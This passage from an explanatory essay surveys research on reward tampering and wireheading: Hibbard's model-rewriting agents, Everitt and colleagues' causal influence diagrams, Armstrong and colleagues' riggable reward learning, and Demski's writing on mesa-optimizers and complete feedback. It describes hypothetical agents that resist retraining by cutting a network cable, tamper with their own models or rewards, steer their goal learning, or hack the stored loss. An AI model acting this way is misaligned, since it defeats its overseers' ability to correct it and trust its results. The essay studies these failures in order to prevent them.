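A robot that can alter its own model has another way to cheat. Suppose it is choosing between two plans for ten tins. It can sort them, with a 30% success rate, or tape up the photograph and rewrite its model to treat the photograph as the real box.

| Plan | Tins in the box, according to the current model | Tins in the box, according to the model it would have afterwards |
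|---|---|---|
| Sort the tins | 3 | 3 |
| Tape up the photograph and rewrite the model | 0 | 10 |

The robot chooses the photograph if it counts the tins recorded in its future model, but it sorts the tins if it judges both plans by its current model. Both versions could have the same training data and current beliefs.

A robot that judges plans by its current model can still seek better information. Suppose cleaning the lens takes as long as two attempts but raises the success rate to 50%. The current model then predicts 8 × 0.5 = 4 tins, so the robot cleans the lens.

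However, the current model is a poor tool for evaluating its own replacement. Under a proper scoring rule, if the current model assigns an event a probability of 0.3, every other forecast has a worse expected score when calculated with that model. A robot that evaluated new models this way would therefore never replace its current one. Hibbard avoids this by having the agent choose a new model based on how well it explains the recorded history, and use its current model to evaluate plans.

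He applies the same forward-looking test to changes in the utility function and proves that an agent won't rewrite its policy. Any rewrite has to look better by the agent's present standards, and the agent already follows the best policy by those standards. The proof assumes a constant discount rate, an environment that can't read or alter the agent's program, and an agent that changes itself only for a strict improvement.

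### Reasons to protect or change a model

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) analyses belief-based rewards with *causal influence diagrams*. In these diagrams, squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else, and solid arrows show what can affect what. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to one of its rewards. Even when there is such a path, the agent may not have a reason to influence it.

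In their version of Hibbard's proposal, the reward function takes as input the agent's *belief state*, the list of numbers the model uses to summarise its history. Retraining can change how a model encodes a belief. One model might encode 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and its successor might encode the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A fixed reward function would then reward the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world had changed.

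Whether the agent has a reason to interfere with such a change depends on how it plans. Some agents take into account that a later model will choose their later actions. For these agents the diagram contains the path

action now → later model → later action → later belief, as the current model would compute it → reward

so the agent may have a reason to preserve its current model. If the robot foresees that tonight's retraining will make it throw tins out of the box, it might disconnect the network cable this afternoon. It would also miss whatever corrections the retraining contained. Its beliefs would then stay wrong because of something it did, without a single ungrounded update.

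Other agents plan as if their current model will choose every future action. If such an agent also ignores what future models might reveal about the world, then under its plan the later model can't affect reward, so the agent has no reason to protect or change the model. This kind of agent can fail to anticipate its own later behaviour, but it doesn't resist retraining.

Both results assume that the model is *private* and that the reward function stays fixed. A model is private if its parameters and belief states affect the world only through the agent's actions. This assumption fails for the robot whose staff read its forecasts and tidy the bin. A different model would produce different forecasts and a tidier bin, which creates a new path to reward even for an agent that ignores later changes of mind. If the reward function could be edited, an agent that cared about its later actions could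 accept a new model and rewrite the reward function to match. Everitt and colleagues handle changes to the reward function separately, with a similar rule under which the agent evaluates future states with its current reward function.

Even when both assumptions hold, the reward function may misinterpret the robot's belief state. Suppose it treats one number in that state as the count of tins, but for shiny boxes the model also uses that number to track reflections. The robot could then earn reward by polishing an empty box. It would still know that the box was empty, but the reward function would misinterpret that knowledge. Everitt and colleagues argue that such errors are at least fixable in principle, because an agent with no reason to tamper with its model leaves the relationship between the world and its beliefs stable.

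The belief state also has to contain the relevant fact. A model trained to predict future observations needs to represent the real contents of the box only if some possible observation could reveal them. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a grid world in which the agent collects diamonds and can stick fake ones onto its own view. Trying to add a fifth fake removes them all. A model that tracked only the doctored view would make a wrong prediction when the fakes came off, so training favours one that remembers where the real diamonds are. If the tape on the robot's camera could never come off, and no other sensor could detect what was in the box, training on prediction would not favour a model that represents the box's real contents.

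These are results about diagrams, and the researchers call for experiments to check whether practical algorithms behave as the diagrams suggest.

### Choosing whom to ask

An agent may also have to learn what it should be aiming for. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes direct self-delusion from a subtler tactic, in which the agent steers its evidence toward a goal that is easier to satisfy. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define two properties that limit this:

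- A learning process is *unriggable* if the agent's behaviour can't change, on average, which reward function it ends up with.
- It is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the environment settle the probabilities of the reward functions, so that the agent's actions only help it discover those facts.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The converse holds, in terms of expected reward functions, if the set of possible environments is rich enough.

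Their example is a child who chooses a career by asking one parent and accepting the answer. Becoming a banker is worth 10 by a banker's standards, and becoming a doctor is worth 1 by a doctor's. The same procedure can have different properties depending on what the child knows about the parents:

| Parents' answers | Effect of choosing whom to ask | Learning process |
|---|---|---|
| Both "banker" or both "doctor", equally likely | None | Uninfluenceable |
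| Each parent equally likely to give either answer, independently | None on average, but decisive when they disagree | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Decisive | Riggable |

In the last case the child asks the mother, becomes a banker and scores 10 instead of 1. Now suppose that asking her takes a point off the score whichever career is right. The child still asks her, since 9 is better than 1. But asking her is a mistake under either goal. Asking the father would have scored 10 instead of 9 if banking is right, and 1 instead of 0 if medicine is. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes a choice that is certain to be worse under every reward function it might learn.

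An agent can also raise its expected reward by not asking. In a grid-world version, the agent knows that both parents would say "doctor", but it gives the two reward functions equal weight until it asks. Collecting the banker's money takes one step, with a penalty of 0.1, so the agent expects a reward of 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. Q-learning found this policy. Under the doctor reward function, which is the correct one here, the agent received −0.1, but it could have received 0.9 by fetching the stethoscope.

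An agent can still manipulate a learning process that is unriggable. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and its aim is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can swap the two aims without swapping the sides, so that it will aim for its opponent to win. Each aim still has a one-half chance, so the process is unriggable, but the agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

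Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any such process uninfluenceable by basing it on what would have happened under a fixed policy. Suppose an agent must maximise whatever reward someone will write in an envelope an hour from now. It can write the message itself. If it must instead maximise the reward that someone would have written had the agent never been switched on, forging a message accomplishes nothing. However, designers have to settle a great deal in advance, because a process that people can modify while the agent runs is almost certainly riggable. Everitt and colleagues add that an agent with an uninfluenceable process may still gather information by unacceptable means, such as interrogating its user.

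*Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* criticises the paper for assuming that reinforcement-learning agents plan to maximise their future reward, when training might give them quite different goals. This criticism is fair for large systems, whose goals nobody specifies directly. But Q-learning led the grid-world agents to avoid questions because doing so scored better, even though they had no explicit goal of manipulating anything.

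Uninfluenceability and stop-gradients therefore prevent different problems. The child's belief about the right career changes only in response to a parent's real answer, and no gradient passes through that answer, so a stop-gradient has nothing to remove. The child manipulates the result by choosing which parent to ask. Conversely, an agent cannot influence the contents of an envelope sealed last year, but a training objective with a bonus for expecting an easy goal could still bias the agent's guess about what is inside.

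### Could training produce a goal about the loss?

The agents discussed so far choose actions because their designers built them to. Supervised training only adjusts a network to give better answers, and Demski's essay argued that it does little to reward a network for making later questions easier. In a 2019 discussion under *Partial Agency*, Wei Dai objected that this might not be enough to make learning run in one direction.

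Suppose training happens to produce a *mesa-optimizer*, a network that plans toward a goal of its own. Its goal might be a low value in the memory location that stores the loss. The network would answer a wide range of questions well, since a good answer is normally the easiest way to lower that value. Once it understood enough about the computer running it, it might instead output a string that exploited a software flaw and overwrote the loss or the correct label. Until then, every label could have been right and every update grounded.

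One objection was that this is very unlikely, because training tends to find goals that are simple and easy to state in terms of the network's inputs. Evolution, for instance, produced animals that care about pain rather than about spreading their DNA, which would take an elaborate model of the world to represent. The response was that simple goals would do worse on sufficiently varied data, so more training and computing power should eventually favour a goal about the loss.

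That response needs cases where the two goals produce different scores. If all the labels are right, a network that aims for true answers and one that aims for a low loss give the same answers, so training can't separate them. Labelling errors, which another reply raised, can provide such cases. Suppose 20 labels in 1,000 are wrong because the answer key calls every dented tin a jar. A truthful network loses points on all 20, while one that aims to match the key can learn to repeat the mistake. If the errors are random, neither network can predict them, so neither has an advantage unless it can access the stored labels.

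The same reply suggested that a goal could drift even after training ends. A system might start out aiming for accurate answers, notice that they always coincide with certain contents of its memory, and gradually come to aim for those contents instead.

*Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* gives a reason, called "finders keepers", to doubt that an agent's desires will shift to the reward signal itself. In the agents it describes, a concept becomes desirable when it helps explain an unexpected reward. A child learns early that sweets predict pleasure. When the child later learns that certain brain signals predict the same pleasure, the reward is no longer a surprise, so the signals gain no appeal. The argument is weaker when labels contain predictable errors, because the original concept then keeps making wrong predictions that a concept of the stored label would explain. The essay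 also distinguishes a weak desire for reward, which competes with other desires, from a strong one that excludes everything else, and describes the weak kind as more likely.

Demski accepted Wei Dai's point. He thinks removing the incentive to influence later questions goes much of the way toward one-directional learning but doesn't guarantee it. His claim holds only if "the rules of the game remain intact". The disagreement is about which goals training finds first, which the mathematics of the loss doesn't determine, and nobody in the exchange offered an experiment.

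### Complete feedback

Demski's later essay *Complete Feedback* approaches the problem in terms of what a trainer can correct. Feedback is *partial* if it reaches only some of a system's beliefs and leaves the system to fill in the rest with its own hypotheses. Reinforcement learning provides partial feedback because the agent receives only sensory data and rewards.

Partial feedback can never rule out every bad hypothesis. While the camera works, "tins in the box are good" and "a high count on the camera is good" predict the same rewards, so even a million trials would not change their relative odds. A trainer could punish the robot for using tape, which would be evidence against the camera hypothesis. But no sequence of rewards can refute a third hypothesis, that whatever raises the reward signal is good, because the punishment also arrives through that signal.

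With *complete* feedback, the trainer can correct any part of the system, including its hypotheses. Demski describes this using *logical induction*, a method in which simulated traders bet on statements and the successful ones gain influence over the system's beliefs. A trainer with complete feedback can add any trader to the market, including one that cancels out another trader's bets.

In the discussion below the essay, Demski proposes calling a system purely epistemic if no part of it optimises for anything except accuracy, with accuracy defined so that the system ignores the effects of its own predictions. He argues that this requires complete feedback, because partial feedback can't remove a hypothesis that predicts well while pursuing some other aim, but that complete feedback isn't enough, because someone still has to recognise that hypothesis and correct it. A hypothesis with enough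 influence might manipulate the trainer into reinforcing it, so the system also has to learn which feedback is legitimate.

A commenter preferred a simpler definition, in which a system is purely epistemic if its updates depend on whether things are true or false, rather than good or bad. This is close to the definition of a grounded update. Demski replied that such updates select for good predictions, and that any sufficiently rich set of hypotheses includes some that predict well and also use their predictions as actions. The commenter thought a capable AI could do without such a rich set, because its world model might be as limited as a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities, with the planning done elsewhere. If so, the agent could still decide to tape over its camera, but designers would know to look for that decision in the planner. They have less assurance with a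 large neural network, because its training doesn't restrict it to hypotheses that only describe the world.

Demski doesn't recommend building a purely epistemic system. Such a system would ignore its own influence, so if it were widely trusted, it could settle on a harmful self-fulfilling forecast, like the one in the bank run example.
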